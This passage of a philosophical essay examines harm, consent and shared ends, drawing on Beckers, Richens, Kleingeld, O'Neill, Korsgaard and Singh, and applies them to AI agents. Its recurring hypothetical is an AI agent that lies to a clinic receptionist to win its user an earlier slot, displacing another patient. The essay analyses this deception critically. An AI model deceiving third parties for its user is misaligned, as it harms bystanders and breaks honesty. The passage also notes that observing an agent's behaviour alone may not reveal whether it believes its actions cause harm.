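- The act, rather than some alternative act, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The refugees' default utility is presumably that of staying alive, so the drone harmed them. It also harmed them *strictly*, meaning the alternative would not have been worse.

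Harm and strict harm don't always coincide, as another case from Beckers and colleagues shows. An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead of it on a highway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but its rules give him ten seconds to react, and the crash is eight seconds away. It steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob. If it had done nothing, he and the other driver would have had much worse injuries. Beckers and colleagues assign Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

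Suppose the manufacturer has given the system only two options, to steer into the fence or to do nothing. Bob's car does not hit the stationary car. If we hold that fixed and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve caused his injury. With a default utility of 1, the car harmed him. But it did not strictly harm him, since doing nothing would have left him with 0, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he would have steered around the obstacle and back into his lane. If he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him too. Beckers and colleagues trace the dispute to a disagreement about which options to count, and they do not try to settle it.

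Bob would have been fine if the car had neither swerved nor hit anything, but that was never going to happen, so it still seems odd to say on that basis that the swerve harmed him. Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg discuss an example with nearly the same structure and deny that it involves any harm.

Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption by distinguishing direct harm from total harm. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, she does no total harm, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. She does direct harm, because the theft leaves Bob worse off if we ignore its effect on Eve. Which kind of harm matters depends on the case. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, and this prevents Eve from stealing $2. Intuitively, Alice harms him. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him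 so that he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice does not harm him, even though the two cases have the same causal structure. Richens and colleagues conclude that the question of whether Alice harmed Bob is ambiguous, since in both cases she harms him directly but not overall.

Beckers and colleagues object that this lets whoever builds the model choose the causal paths that give the answer they want. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition implies harm where there is none. In their example, an officer could swim out to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, but nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. Yet if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and then add a rescue, the soldier lives,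 so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed him.

This objection is strong because the case has the same structure as the drone case. In both, a different decision would have set off another deadly attack, and we find harm only if we assume that attack would not have happened. The cases seem to differ in that the drone itself killed the refugees, while the officer only failed to save someone. If that is right, holding facts fixed is not enough to define harm, and we must also distinguish harming people from failing to protect them.

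### Should we give up the notion of harm?

Puzzles like these led the philosopher Ben Bradley to propose replacing the notion of harm with better-behaved notions. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he describes attempts to explain harm as a "mess", because the counterfactual account faces counterexamples that seem fatal and no other account has gained much support. He calls harm itself a "Frankensteinian jumble". Two problems seem very serious to him: pre-emption, and how to distinguish harming someone from merely failing to benefit them.

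Suppose Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by setting Robin's default utility to his utility without the clubs, since nothing entitles him to expect any. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought his caddy Robin new clubs every season, the default would plausibly be that Robin gets them, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdicts using a default action instead of a default utility.

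Default actions and default utilities both have problems. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the formula compares the prescription with itself and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline and need not be the right thing to do, so one can compare the prescription with no treatment. They in turn criticise default utilities. If a thief takes money from Bob's account and a colleague pays it back, Bob ends up where he started. He is not below his default utility, so on the rival definition the thief did not harm him.

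Elizabeth Harman has proposed an account of harm that avoids comparisons, on which you harm someone if you cause them pain, disease, disability, death or certain other bad states. This gives the right result for the refugees, and it does not imply that Batman harms Robin. But Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings harms them, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state.

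Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default and consider this flexibility an advantage. If two people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life, the definition can represent their disagreement as one about the default. This answers Bradley only in part, because although claims about harm become precise once somebody supplies a default, he could reply that harm remains a jumble if every type of case needs a different one. In the cases of the caddy and the waiter, the default is what the person was entitled to expect, so it might be clearer to talk about entitlements directly. Someone who builds AI agents can perhaps accept varying defaults. They need to specify which losses the agent should avoid causing, and they can use one default for medicines and another for appointments.

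### What an agent's behaviour reveals about harm

Even when everyone agrees on the default, nobody can observe what would have happened under it. The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 rests on the assumption that the allergy is equally common among robust and other patients. If only robust patients had the allergy, the harm would be 0.2, because everyone the treatment killed would have recovered without it. If no robust patient had it, the harm would be 0. Half of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive in all three cases, so we can't tell from survival rates which case is true.

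Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a related result about inferring how much harm an AI agent *believes* its decisions cause. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people observe it. Even then, observing the agent's decisions and their results only narrows its expected harm to a range, because internal models that disagree about what would otherwise have happened can fit the same observations. For example, an agent could prescribe treatment 2 to the same patients, with the same results, whether it believes the treatment kills only patients who would otherwise have died or only patients who would otherwise have recovered.

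Bellot and colleagues make a stronger claim in their introduction, that one provably cannot infer an AI's perception of harm from its behaviour alone. Their theorem is weaker than this, because the range is sometimes narrow. If every patient survives a treatment, then it killed nobody who would have lived without it, and an agent that predicts its effects correctly must believe this too. The theorem still implies that testers who only watch an agent will often be unable to tell a harmless policy from a harmful one. They would need to examine the agent's internal model or make further assumptions.

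*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that narrow down the possible answers to a question, such as which disease a patient has, and require a human expert to choose from the shortlist. These systems can make experts more accurate on average but can still do harm, because an expert who would have found the right answer alone cannot give it if the shortlist leaves it out.

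To measure this harm, Straitouri and colleagues assume that shortening the list never turns an expert's correct choice into a mistake, as long as the right answer stays on it. The system then does harm only when an expert would have been right alone and the shortlist omits the right answer. Researchers can estimate how often this happens from experts' unaided answers, before anybody uses the system. But no experiment can verify the assumption, because it concerns what the same expert would have done with a different list. Straitouri and colleagues also use a weaker assumption about average success rates, which experiments can test, but it gives only upper and lower limits on the harm. They applied their method to data from two studies of human predictions and found a trade-off between reducing harm and improving accuracy.

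### Which default for the displaced patient?

To illustrate how much a judgment of harm depends on the default, suppose that seeing the doctor on Tuesday is worth 1 to the displaced patient and seeing her on Friday is worth 0.7.

If the default is that the agent makes no call, the patient would have kept his Tuesday appointment, and the harm is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The default could instead be an honest call, in which the agent describes the user's condition truthfully and the receptionist decides whether it is urgent. Suppose an honest call would have won the slot 40% of the time. In those cases the patient would have waited until Friday anyway, so the lie harms him only in the other 60%, and the expected harm is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

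Both figures are correct. The first measures the difference the agent's involvement made, and 0.18 measures the difference its dishonesty made. If the patient's grievance is that someone lied to take his appointment, the honest call seems the better default, because the user was free to have an agent call the clinic.

Pre-emption can reduce the harm further. Suppose another user's agent was about to call with the same lie five minutes later. Without our agent's call, the patient would still have lost Tuesday, so the total harm is 0. This could easily happen if many people used copies of the same agent, and each copy could then truthfully claim to have made no difference. The direct harm is still 0.3, since it ignores what the other agent would have done. Beckers and colleagues' definition also counts the lie as harmful, as long as the patient's default utility is 1.

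Whether the default utility is 1 depends on what the clinic has promised. If it had confirmed his appointment for Tuesday, he could reasonably expect to be seen then. If it promises only to see each patient within the week, one could argue for a default of 0.7, in which case he would not be below the default and the lie would not have harmed him. Some philosophers would instead base the default on a person's boundaries, but it is not obvious that an appointment falls within them.

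### Why harm is not enough

Suppose instead that a woman had called and truthfully reported severe chest pain, and the receptionist had given her the Tuesday appointment. The displaced patient would have lost 0.3 compared with no call, the same as he lost through the lie, but he would have had no complaint against the woman or the receptionist. Since the amount of harm is the same in both cases, it cannot explain why he has a complaint only about the lie. Giving harm more weight would not help, because a larger λ would count equally against both calls.

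We could always use what the person ought to have done as the default, but we would then need a judgement about wrongs to measure harm, and could not use the harm to establish the wrong. This default gives plausible results, but only because we have already decided which calls are acceptable. The woman with chest pain does no harm, because she did what she ought to have done, and the lying agent does an expected harm of 0.18.

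The repair also fails when a wrong does no damage, as with the uninvited guest who naps in someone's bed. If an honest call had been certain to get the Tuesday appointment, the agent's lie would have left the patient no worse off than an honest call would have, but it would still have been a lie.

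## Consent: whether the person agreed and could have refused

An AI agent that lies to a receptionist can give her grounds for complaint even if the lie harms nobody, because she never agreed to what the agent was really doing. Similarly, driving off in a neighbour's car is theft unless she has agreed to lend it. If someone naps in your bed while you are out, you can object even if he does no damage, because you never said he could come in.

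One test for consent is whether the person agreed, and another is whether she could have refused. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ when people are unconscious, desperate or badly informed.

### What counts as agreeing

On the simplest test, you use someone merely as a means if you use them without their actual consent, which is agreement they have in fact given. The test needs conditions on what counts as agreeing, because a fraudster's victims also say yes. Pauline Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (2020), requires that the person be competent and mature enough to decide, and that nobody has manipulated or deceived them into agreeing. They must also understand the relevant information, including what end they will serve, how the other person plans to use them and what this will demand of them.

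The receptionist's yes fails the information condition. She knows she is moving an appointment, but she wrongly thinks she is doing it for someone who cannot wait. A mistake about the caller's age would probably not matter in the same way, because it would not change what she thought the call was for. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent must always be explicit, and whether someone who agrees to a general policy thereby agrees to each application of it. The second question is important for AI agents because many people have accepted an organisation's terms, but few have agreed to the particular things an agent did under them.

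Genuine consent does not make everything permissible. For example, a person should not agree to help deceive someone else, and nobody should ask them to. A duty to agree also cannot replace actual agreement. Even if an egoist ought to give money to a good cause, someone who tricks him into giving it uses him merely as a means.

### Consent as a condition of acting

Kleingeld thinks you can use someone merely as a means even if they happen to agree. Suppose a genocidal dictator subjects people from the group she is exterminating to dangerous medical experiments. One victim genuinely consents because he believes the results will save many lives, but the dictator doesn't care. If actual consent were enough, she would be using every victim except him merely as a means. This is hard to believe, since she treats them all the same way and would have gone ahead whatever he said.

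The account that Kleingeld proposes instead is about how the person who acts reasons. You use someone merely as a means if and only if:

1. you use them as a means to one of your ends, and
2. you do not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on their genuine actual consent to serving that end in that way.

The dictator meets both conditions with every victim. Even if she took only volunteers because that amused her, she would still meet them, since she could just as easily decide tomorrow to take the people who protest loudest.

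The person must agree to the particular use, and approving of the other's general policy is not enough. A job applicant may approve of a firm's policy of offering fair terms and still prefer to work elsewhere, and his approval gives the firm no right to his labour. Kleingeld finds the same idea in Kant's lectures, where Kant says that a servant "must also will it".

The account depends on the reasoning of the person who acts, so that person's mistaken beliefs about consent matter. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, Kleingeld (2024) imagines a careful medical researcher who uses only volunteers, but one subject's identical twin consents in her place as a prank. According to Kleingeld, the researcher has done nothing wrong and has not used the subject merely as a means. A second researcher experiments on people she believes have not consented. She uses them merely as means, even if they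 have all told the researcher's twin, without her knowledge, that they agree. But a false belief is no excuse if the person is to blame for holding it. A man who has sex with a woman despite her visible discomfort cannot defend himself by saying that he thought she consented.

These verdicts are plausible for the two researchers but less satisfying for the subject with the prankster twin, who has undergone an experiment she never agreed to. Samuel Kahn (2022), in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, read the 2020 account as centred on the person used, on the grounds that it requires her to *know* the plan, not merely to have it explained to her. The prank shows that Kleingeld's account is less centred on that person than Kahn thought. A blameless researcher can satisfy it even when the subject lacks what makes consent valuable to her.

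### An emergency patient, a patch of shade and a desperate mother

Critics have tested the standard of actual consent against cases where people cannot consent, where nobody would think of asking them, and where they agree to something terrible.

A patient arrives at an emergency room unconscious and badly injured. The doctor judges that only an experimental technique for preventing blood loss can save him, so she includes him in a study of it without his consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that actual-consent accounts, including Kleingeld's, imply that she uses him merely as a means, which seems implausible.

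Kleingeld replies that we may presume people who suddenly collapse want to go on living, unless we find evidence against it, such as a living will that refuses resuscitation. So the doctor may presume the patient consents to treatment. She may not presume he consents to being a research subject, but researchers in such cases ordinarily ask as soon as they can and exclude the patient's data if he refuses.

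Separating the treatment from the study is reasonable. But presumed consent is not actual consent, so the account no longer rests on actual consent alone and also needs a rule about what we may presume. Kleingeld argues only that presuming a wish to live is morally better than rolling dice or letting people die for lack of proof. That seems sufficient for the emergency patient, but it gives little guidance to an agent that has to guess whether a stranger would mind having her meeting moved.

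The case of the shade is harder to answer, although it seems trivial. The sun is in a woman's eyes, so she moves to where a man's body blocks the light, without asking him. On Kleingeld's account she uses him merely as a means, because she does not make her use of him conditional on his consent. Paul Formosa has proposed exceptions for people who cannot consent and for people whom reason requires or forbids to consent, but none of these covers a competent man in this situation.

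A defender could deny that the woman uses the *man*. Kleingeld holds that a thief uses a bag's owner because the bag belongs to the owner, and a shadow doesn't belong to anybody. The critic can answer that the man's body casts the shadow. The defender might reply that the woman does nothing to his body and takes nothing he has a right to withhold. This seems correct, but it means we have to know what a person has authority over before we can tell whether anyone needs his consent. The absence of consent therefore cannot fully explain the wrong.

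In the last case, a mother cannot afford a good education for her children. A rich man offers to send them to excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and accepts it. He has not threatened to make her worse off than she would have been without him, so on one common definition he has not coerced her. If voluntary, informed consent is enough to keep someone from being used merely as a means, he does not use her that way.

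Kleingeld's account handles the case of the willing slave well because it covers more than the moment of agreement. She points out that anyone who takes a slave, even a willing one, must at that moment adopt the principle of using her whether or not she continues to consent. If he made each use conditional on her consent, she would be his servant, not his slave. A master who lets his slaves rest in the midday heat still uses them merely as means, because he alone decides whether they rest.

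But suppose the rich man changes the offer so that the mother may leave whenever she likes, and he stops paying the school fees if she does. Her work is as degrading as before, but now he does make it conditional on her consent. Kleingeld would have to say that this consent is not genuine. She says something similar about sweatshop workers and people who buy overpriced water in an emergency, though she grants that there is room for debate. They agree only because they have no other way to meet their basic needs. But desperation alone can't invalidate consent. A patient who will die without an operation also has no real alternative, and we still take his consent seriously. The difference seems to be that the surgeon offers him reasonable terms, while the rich man takes advantage of the mother. If so, we need some idea of fair terms before we can decide whose consent is genuine.

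### Whether a refusal would have worked

Onora O'Neill also thinks that a person's agreement can be worthless. One of her reasons, Kahn reports, is that if Marx was right, people may agree to bad treatment because of false consciousness, a distorted picture of their own situation. She therefore asks whether the person *could* have consented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that you use someone merely as a means if they cannot consent to how you use them, and that they can consent only if they could have stopped you by refusing.

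Deception fails this test because the victim does not know what there is to refuse. Suppose a dishonest repairer tells a customer that her refrigerator needs an expensive part, and she authorises the work. She could have turned down the repair, but she had no chance to refuse being lied to, because the lie would not have worked if she had known about it.

A victim of coercion knows what is happening, but her agreement isn't consent because refusing would make no difference. A mugger who points a gun at you and demands your money will take it by force if you refuse.

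The test explains why both wrongs are serious even when the loss is small. But false consciousness, the difficulty that led O'Neill away from actual consent, is a problem for possible consent too, as Kahn notes. If a distorted outlook can invalidate someone's consent, it can presumably also leave her unable to refuse. The test does no better with the shade example, since a man who hasn't noticed the woman standing behind him can't refuse to shade her.

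Christine Korsgaard defends a related test, which an action fails if its nature makes consent impossible. Kleingeld objects that some killings pass this test. Suppose a surgeon takes a healthy man's organs without asking him, to save five patients. Nothing in the nature of organ removal makes consent impossible, since an extreme altruist could agree to it, so the surgeon apparently does not use the man merely as a means. Kahn replies that for Korsgaard the nature of an action depends on the principle behind it. A surgeon who would operate whatever the man said is doing something different from one who would stop if he refused, and nobody can consent to what the first surgeon does. This is a good reply, but it brings the possible consent test very close to Kleingeld's view, because it makes the surgeon's willingness to accept a refusal decisive.

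### The jogger, the drug and the surprise party

In the standard objection to O'Neill's test, a jogger collapses in a park and a passer-by gives her CPR. Because she is unconscious, she cannot refuse, so the test implies that he uses her merely as a means.

Kleingeld, who faces the same objection, answers that an ordinary rescuer does not use the jogger at all. His end is to save her life, and his means is CPR. A man who roams the parks looking for joggers to resuscitate so that he can become famous does use the jogger merely as a means, but Kleingeld denies that he ought to leave her on the ground. Kleingeld compares him to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the normal price only because it is good for business. Both do what duty requires, but for a bad reason. Saving the jogger's life still does not entitle the man to post pictures of himself giving her CPR.

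This answer would also help O'Neill, but only against critics who accept that a doctor does not use the patient she saves, which is disputed. Another way to save the test is to revise it so that you use someone merely as a means if *something you do* makes her unable to consent to your use of her. The passer-by did not cause the jogger's collapse, so he passes. The repairer and the mugger still fail, because the repairer's lie and the mugger's gun make their victims unable to consent.

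The revision fails when one person makes the victim unable to refuse and another takes advantage of it. Someone drugs a man, and another person, who had no part in the drugging, finds him unconscious and sexually assaults him. Because the attacker did not make his victim unable to refuse, the revised test implies that he does not use him merely as a means, and no correct test of consent could imply that.

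If we add that it is also wrong to *take advantage* of somebody's inability to refuse, we need to explain why the attacker does this and the rescuer doesn't, since both act on someone who is unconscious. Kleingeld's idea of presumed consent explains the difference. We may presume that a collapsed jogger wants to live, but not that an unconscious man wants sex with a stranger. A test that requires consent the person has given or may be presumed to give therefore handles both cases.

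The possible-consent test has more trouble with harmless lies. You are planning a surprise party for your wife, and her sister asks where you will be on Saturday afternoon. The sister can't keep a secret, so you lie to her and rely on her to pass the lie on and calm your wife's suspicions. Your lie leaves her unable to refuse her part in this, so both versions of the test imply that you use her merely as a means. Some philosophers accept this implication, but others find it absurd. Parfit describes a case with higher stakes, in which a murderer will kill a witness unless he comes to believe something false, and the only way to convince him is to lie to the witness so that she sincerely repeats the lie to him.

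The witness is awake and nearby, and the only reason we don't ask for her consent is that asking would ruin the plan. If it is enough that she would have agreed, because the lie saves her life, then we are asking what she has reason to accept, or perhaps whether she shares the aim of the lie, rather than whether she could refuse. Consent is harder to presume for the sister-in-law, who might be angry that you thought she couldn't keep quiet.

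| Case | Test: she could not refuse | Test: you made her unable to refuse | Test: no consent, given or presumable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest repairer | Merely a means | Merely a means | Merely a means |
| Mugger | Merely a means | Merely a means | Merely a means |
| Rescuer of the jogger | Merely a means (implausible) | Not shown | Not merely a means |
| Attacker of a man whom someone else drugged | Merely a means | Not shown (implausible) | Merely a means |
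| Lie about the party | Merely a means (disputed) | Merely a means (disputed) | Depends on what one may presume |

If two muggers attack you and you push one into the other to get away, you use the mugger you push, and he cannot stop you by objecting. Yet almost nobody thinks you act wrongly. The prohibition on using people who can't refuse could include an exception for people who are defending themselves or others against being used. We could also give up Kant's view that the prohibition is absolute, and say that using someone who can't refuse always counts seriously against an act, but not always decisively.

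### Asking everyone an agent affects

Computer scientists usually treat consent as a matter between a program and its user. Munindar Singh's *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) extends it to other people. Singh models an agent as part of a small society of people, organisations, the software that helps them, and the legal and social norms that apply to them all. An agent acts responsibly if it promotes its own user's values without violating those of others. Designers therefore need to specify both a society whose rules lead to as few unethical outcomes as possible, as judged by the people with a stake in it, and agents that respect its norms and those people's values.

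In Singh's example, Alice's agent wants to post a photograph of her with her friends on a picture-sharing app. Alice may already have consented, but the picture also affects her friends' privacy, so the agent must obtain their consent "explicitly or otherwise". More generally, Singh says that ideally anyone whom an action adversely affects or might adversely affect must consent to it.

He also collects criteria for valid consent from law and philosophy and sorts them into three groups, following Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication:

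- Objective criteria concern the act of consenting. It must be observable to others, and nobody may coerce it.
- Subjective criteria concern the person's state of mind. She must be mentally fit, pay attention, intend to consent, and have true and sufficiently complete beliefs about what she is consenting to.
- Practical criteria concern the setting. The law must allow her to consent, for example because she is old enough, and the party seeking consent must not mislead her or hold her in subjection.

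The receptionist's agreement meets the objective criteria, since she says yes and nobody threatens her. It fails the criteria in the other two groups, because she has a false belief about the case and the caller caused it. Singh also uses the legal theorist Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability, which better explains the prank with the twins. Someone who causes harm without the other person's true consent does wrong, and someone who acts without believing they have consent is culpable. The careful researcher is not culpable, but the subject can still say that something wrong happened to her.

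Singh proposes a research programme rather than a finished system, and he states his rule only as an ideal. Taken literally, it would forbid nearly everything an agent might do. An agent that buys the last ticket to a concert makes the next customer worse off, and one that applies for a job reduces every other applicant's chances. To obey the rule, the agent would have to find everyone affected and get their consent, including people who have yet to decide that they want the ticket, and any one of them could veto the action. Doing nothing could also break the rule, if a failure to act can adversely affect the user without her consent.

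It is easier to defend a narrower rule, under which an agent needs consent only for actions that might otherwise infringe someone's autonomy or authority. Singh himself says that consent legitimises such actions. Under this rule, the agent may buy the ticket, because the next customer has no authority over the ticket, but it needs the friends' consent to post the photograph if they have a say over pictures of themselves. But as with the shade, someone has to decide what falls under each person's authority before the agent can know whom to ask.

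People could instead consent to the rules, and not to each action. Concert-goers accept that tickets go to whoever buys first, and Singh notes that an agent must consent to its role in a system whose norms will bind it. But he also recounts the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection to John Locke, who held that governments rest on the consent of the governed but counted merely living in a country as tacit consent to its laws. Pitkin argued that this makes consent meaningless, because those who refuse live under the same laws as those who agree. An agent that treats using the internet as consent to its behaviour would make the same mistake.

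### Consent that spreads and people who hear nothing

Even the user's own consent is hard to track when an agent does many things in a row. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of thirty experts who met to identify the main privacy and security problems of AI agents. Existing systems mostly treat consent as a single event, in which a person agrees to one use by one service. But if a user tells an agent to reserve a table, it may send her address to one restaurant, fail to get a table, and try another. The first restaurant keeps her address, although she might have preferred to deal only with the second.

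If a person withdraws consent while several agents are working on a task, the withdrawal may not reach all of them, and one may carry on as if she still agreed. On O'Neill's test, her consent has then become impossible, because her refusal no longer stops the work. This can happen without anyone deceiving or threatening her.

Asking the user before every step would not solve this. Jenkins and colleagues point out that cookie banners have taught people to click without reading. They suggest asking only when the agent departs from what it expects the user to want, and requiring stronger proof of consent, such as authentication, for sensitive decisions. Where to set the threshold remains an open question. They also ask, but do not answer, whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who have never interacted with it.

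A bystander can't refuse something she knows nothing about. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what public documents reveal about how people can check and challenge agents' actions. They sampled 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder recorded whether each item clearly described certain features, described them only in part, left them unclear or showed that they were missing.

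Effects on third parties were clear in 30 items, partly visible in 15 and unclear in 18. An item was clear on contestability only if it described a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy. A feedback form without a documented review did not count. Only 1 of the 63 items clearly described such a route, 28 did so in part, 31 were unclear and 3 showed that it was missing. The one clear item was a general framework for designing AI systems that people can contest, and did not describe a working agent. By contrast, 40 items clearly described the tools an agent uses to act, and 37 clearly described records of what it does.

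The coder did not score notice, so there is no figure for how often third parties learn that an agent has affected them. Shi and DiFranzo say, without giving a count, that documents which acknowledged such effects rarely provided notice or a reference number that an outsider could use to identify the action. They chose items that described agents in unusual detail, so the sample is not representative, and no second coder checked the results. The counts also cover only what the documents describe, so they could miss an excellent complaints office that a company's engineers never write about. But an affected person often has only public information to go on, and on this evidence she will seldom learn from it how to object.

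Their remedy starts before the agent acts, with permissions that specify people as well as resources, so that access to a shared calendar does not include authority to cancel somebody else's meeting. Afterwards, an affected person should be able to find out what the agent did to her, on what basis, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected. This would let her use the authority that Darwall thinks a wronged person has, but it would not amount to consent, because she learns of the action only once it is over.

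### The receptionist's yes and the patient's silence

The agent's treatment of the receptionist fails both tests, because she said yes under a false belief and could not refuse a deception she didn't know about.

Kleingeld's account also applies to the user, if we treat the agent as his way of getting what he wants from the clinic. If he tells it to get the earliest appointment and does not care how, he has not made his use of the receptionist conditional on her consent, even if the agent happens to tell the truth. He resembles the dictator with the consenting victim, though on a very small scale. A user who tells the agent to ask honestly and accept a refusal does make it conditional. So does a user who reasonably relies on a product that behaves this way, provided he would not want it to behave otherwise. A developer who makes the agent honest only because lying would drive customers away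 is more like Kant's shopkeeper, since the receptionist gets the treatment she is owed, but for a reason that might not last.

If the receptionist recognises the lie and books the appointment anyway, it is less clear what she has agreed to. Kahn discusses a lender who recognises a false promise but hands over the money because he wants to help. Defenders of possible consent say that he consents to giving the money but not to the borrower's attempt to deceive him. By the same reasoning, the receptionist agrees to the booking but still has reason to resent the call.

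Nobody asked the displaced patient whether he would give up Tuesday, but neither test applies to him if it is limited to people whom somebody uses, because the agent's plan did not depend on him. Kleingeld would not conclude that he has no complaint. A mine owner who dumps chemicals on a neighbour's land because it is convenient uses her merely as a means. If he carelessly lets them seep into her well, he does not use her, but he still fails to treat her as an end. The patient could likewise have a complaint without having been used, though the example does not show that he has one.

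Singh's rule extends the requirement of consent to everyone an action affects. As Kleingeld reads her, O'Neill also asks whether everyone affected could agree to the principle behind the action. But if the patient must actually have agreed, the requirement would also count acceptable bookings as wrongs. The clinic didn't ask him before giving his place to the woman who truthfully reported chest pain, and people who lose out to ordinary, honest bookings haven't agreed to them either. Since consent is missing in all these cases, its absence cannot explain why he has a complaint only about the lie.

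Consent to rules works better. Suppose the clinic told the patient when he registered that it might move him to make room for urgent cases, and he accepted. He agreed to give up his Tuesday appointment to the woman with chest pain, but not to someone whose case wasn't urgent, so the agent's lie led the clinic to move him without his permission. He could challenge the change if the clinic explained why it moved him and let him ask for a review, but a text message with only the new time would give him no reason to suspect anything.

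This works only if he actually accepted the rule, not if the clinic merely assumes that all its registered patients have. It also doesn't cover someone who has never registered with the clinic and calls an hour later, hoping for an appointment on Tuesday. She finds the day full because of the same lie, but she hasn't accepted any rules that the agent could have broken.

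## Shared ends: whether the person could take part in the agent's purpose

The lie about the surprise party is a hard case for consent tests because your wife's sister cannot refuse a plan she doesn't know about. But she probably wants the party to be a surprise as much as you do. If this is why the lie seems innocent, perhaps what matters is whether the people we use could share our purposes. Kant's complaint that the deceived lender does not "contain the end" of the false promise suggests the same idea.

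According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people share an end if both are trying to bring it about, or have chosen to try. In an honest loan, as Kleingeld describes it, the lender takes on the borrower's end of having the money for a time. Under the end-sharing test, you use someone merely as a means if you use them for an end that they *cannot* share. You can therefore pass the test even if the other person has different aims. A locksmith may not care whether you get back into your flat, but he can adopt that aim when you hire him.

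### Proximate and ultimate ends

The deceived lender might share the borrower's ultimate end of curing cancer. If that were enough, almost any fraud in a good cause would pass the test. Defenders of the test therefore look at the proximate end, which is what the agent aims to bring about directly by using the person. In this case, the proximate end is getting money that the borrower will never repay.

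In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a distant ultimate end, someone uses another person to improve her violin playing, so that she can join an orchestra and put her little sisters through college. If the other person is her teacher, he must be able to share the aim of improving her playing, but he need not care about her sisters. Limiting the test to the immediate aim also protects people with unpopular aims. A bookseller can share a customer's aim of getting a book, even if the customer will use it to write political speeches the bookseller hates.

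The right way to describe a proximate end is not always clear. A lender can share the borrower's end if it is described as getting $100, but not if it is described as getting $100 and keeping it forever. The second description is right because keeping the money is part of what the borrower wants. The choice is harder when someone lies only because lying is the quickest way to get something innocent.

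### Sharing the end would be a contradiction

Thomas Hill reads "cannot" as logical impossibility. Someone who makes a loan believes he will get his money back. If he also aimed never to get it back, he would be giving the money away, not lending it. So nobody can make a loan and share the borrower's end of never repaying it.

Hill's reading explains the false promise but not a mugging. Suppose a man points a gun at a passer-by to get $100. She might already have been planning to give him $100 and fail to recognise him in the dark. She would then share his end while he robbed her. This is very unlikely but not contradictory, so Hill's reading does not show that muggers use their victims merely as means.

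There is a similar counterexample even for the loan. A lender might expect repayment and still share the borrower's end of never repaying, because he hopes a default will ruin her reputation. Lina Papadaki replies that this man isn't making a loan, because a lender must want and hope to be repaid as well as expect it. That seems too strict. A pawnbroker who hopes his customer will never come back for her ring has still lent her money. Even if Papadaki is right about loans, her reply doesn't apply to muggings, because people can hand over their money at gunpoint whatever they hope for.

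### The person gets no chance to choose

Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that when a borrower makes a false promise, the lender cannot share the borrower's end because the borrower's behaviour prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to it. The false promise hides that end from the lender.

This is close to O'Neill's test of whether the person could have refused, and it explains the mugging better than Hill's reading does. Even a passer-by who had planned to give the man $100 cannot choose whether to give it once he points a gun at her.

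The standard counterexample involves some young men on their first hike in the Rocky Mountains. Late in the afternoon they have no water and don't know the way down. They see a hiker who parked where they did, and they follow him to safety. They could tell him, but they are embarrassed to depend on him, so they make sure he never notices them. This prevents him from choosing whether to help, so on Korsgaard's reading they use him merely as a means and act wrongly, which many people would find absurd.

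Under Papadaki's proposed amendment, a person cannot share your end if you prevent them from choosing whether to contribute to it *and* they have a right that you not prevent this. The hiker presumably has no right to decide whether other people walk down the mountain behind him, so the young men do nothing wrong. The lender does have a right to decide what happens to his money.

The amendment gives the right verdicts only if we already know which rights people have. Suppose an AI agent watches a skilled investor's public trades and copies them without her knowledge. To decide whether the agent resembles the hikers or the false borrower, we need to know whether she has a right to control how others use her public trades. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that Korsgaard and Kant may not have wanted the account to depend on a theory of rights.

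### Sharing the end would be irrational

Another reading, developed by Samuel Kerstein, looks at the person's other aims rather than their rights. It relies on what Hill calls the hypothetical imperative, which says that if you will an end, you ought either to will the necessary means in your power or to give up the end. Suppose you intend to buy a house now, but you also intend to give your niece the money you know you need for the down payment. You are being irrational because one of your aims defeats the other, and you can fix this by keeping the money or giving up the plan to buy the house.

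On this reading, a person cannot share your end if two conditions hold:

1. They have an end of their own that they could not pursue together with yours without violating the hypothetical imperative.
2. They would be unwilling to give up their end, even if they knew the likely effects of your success.

The lender wants to pay his rent and buy groceries, and perhaps just to have his money back. If he also aimed never to get it back, he would be working against himself. The passer-by usually has similar plans for her $100. The test also rules out a doctor's plan to kill a healthy patient for his heart and lungs. The patient wants to attend his daughter's wedding, and he would not give this up even if he knew his organs would save lives.

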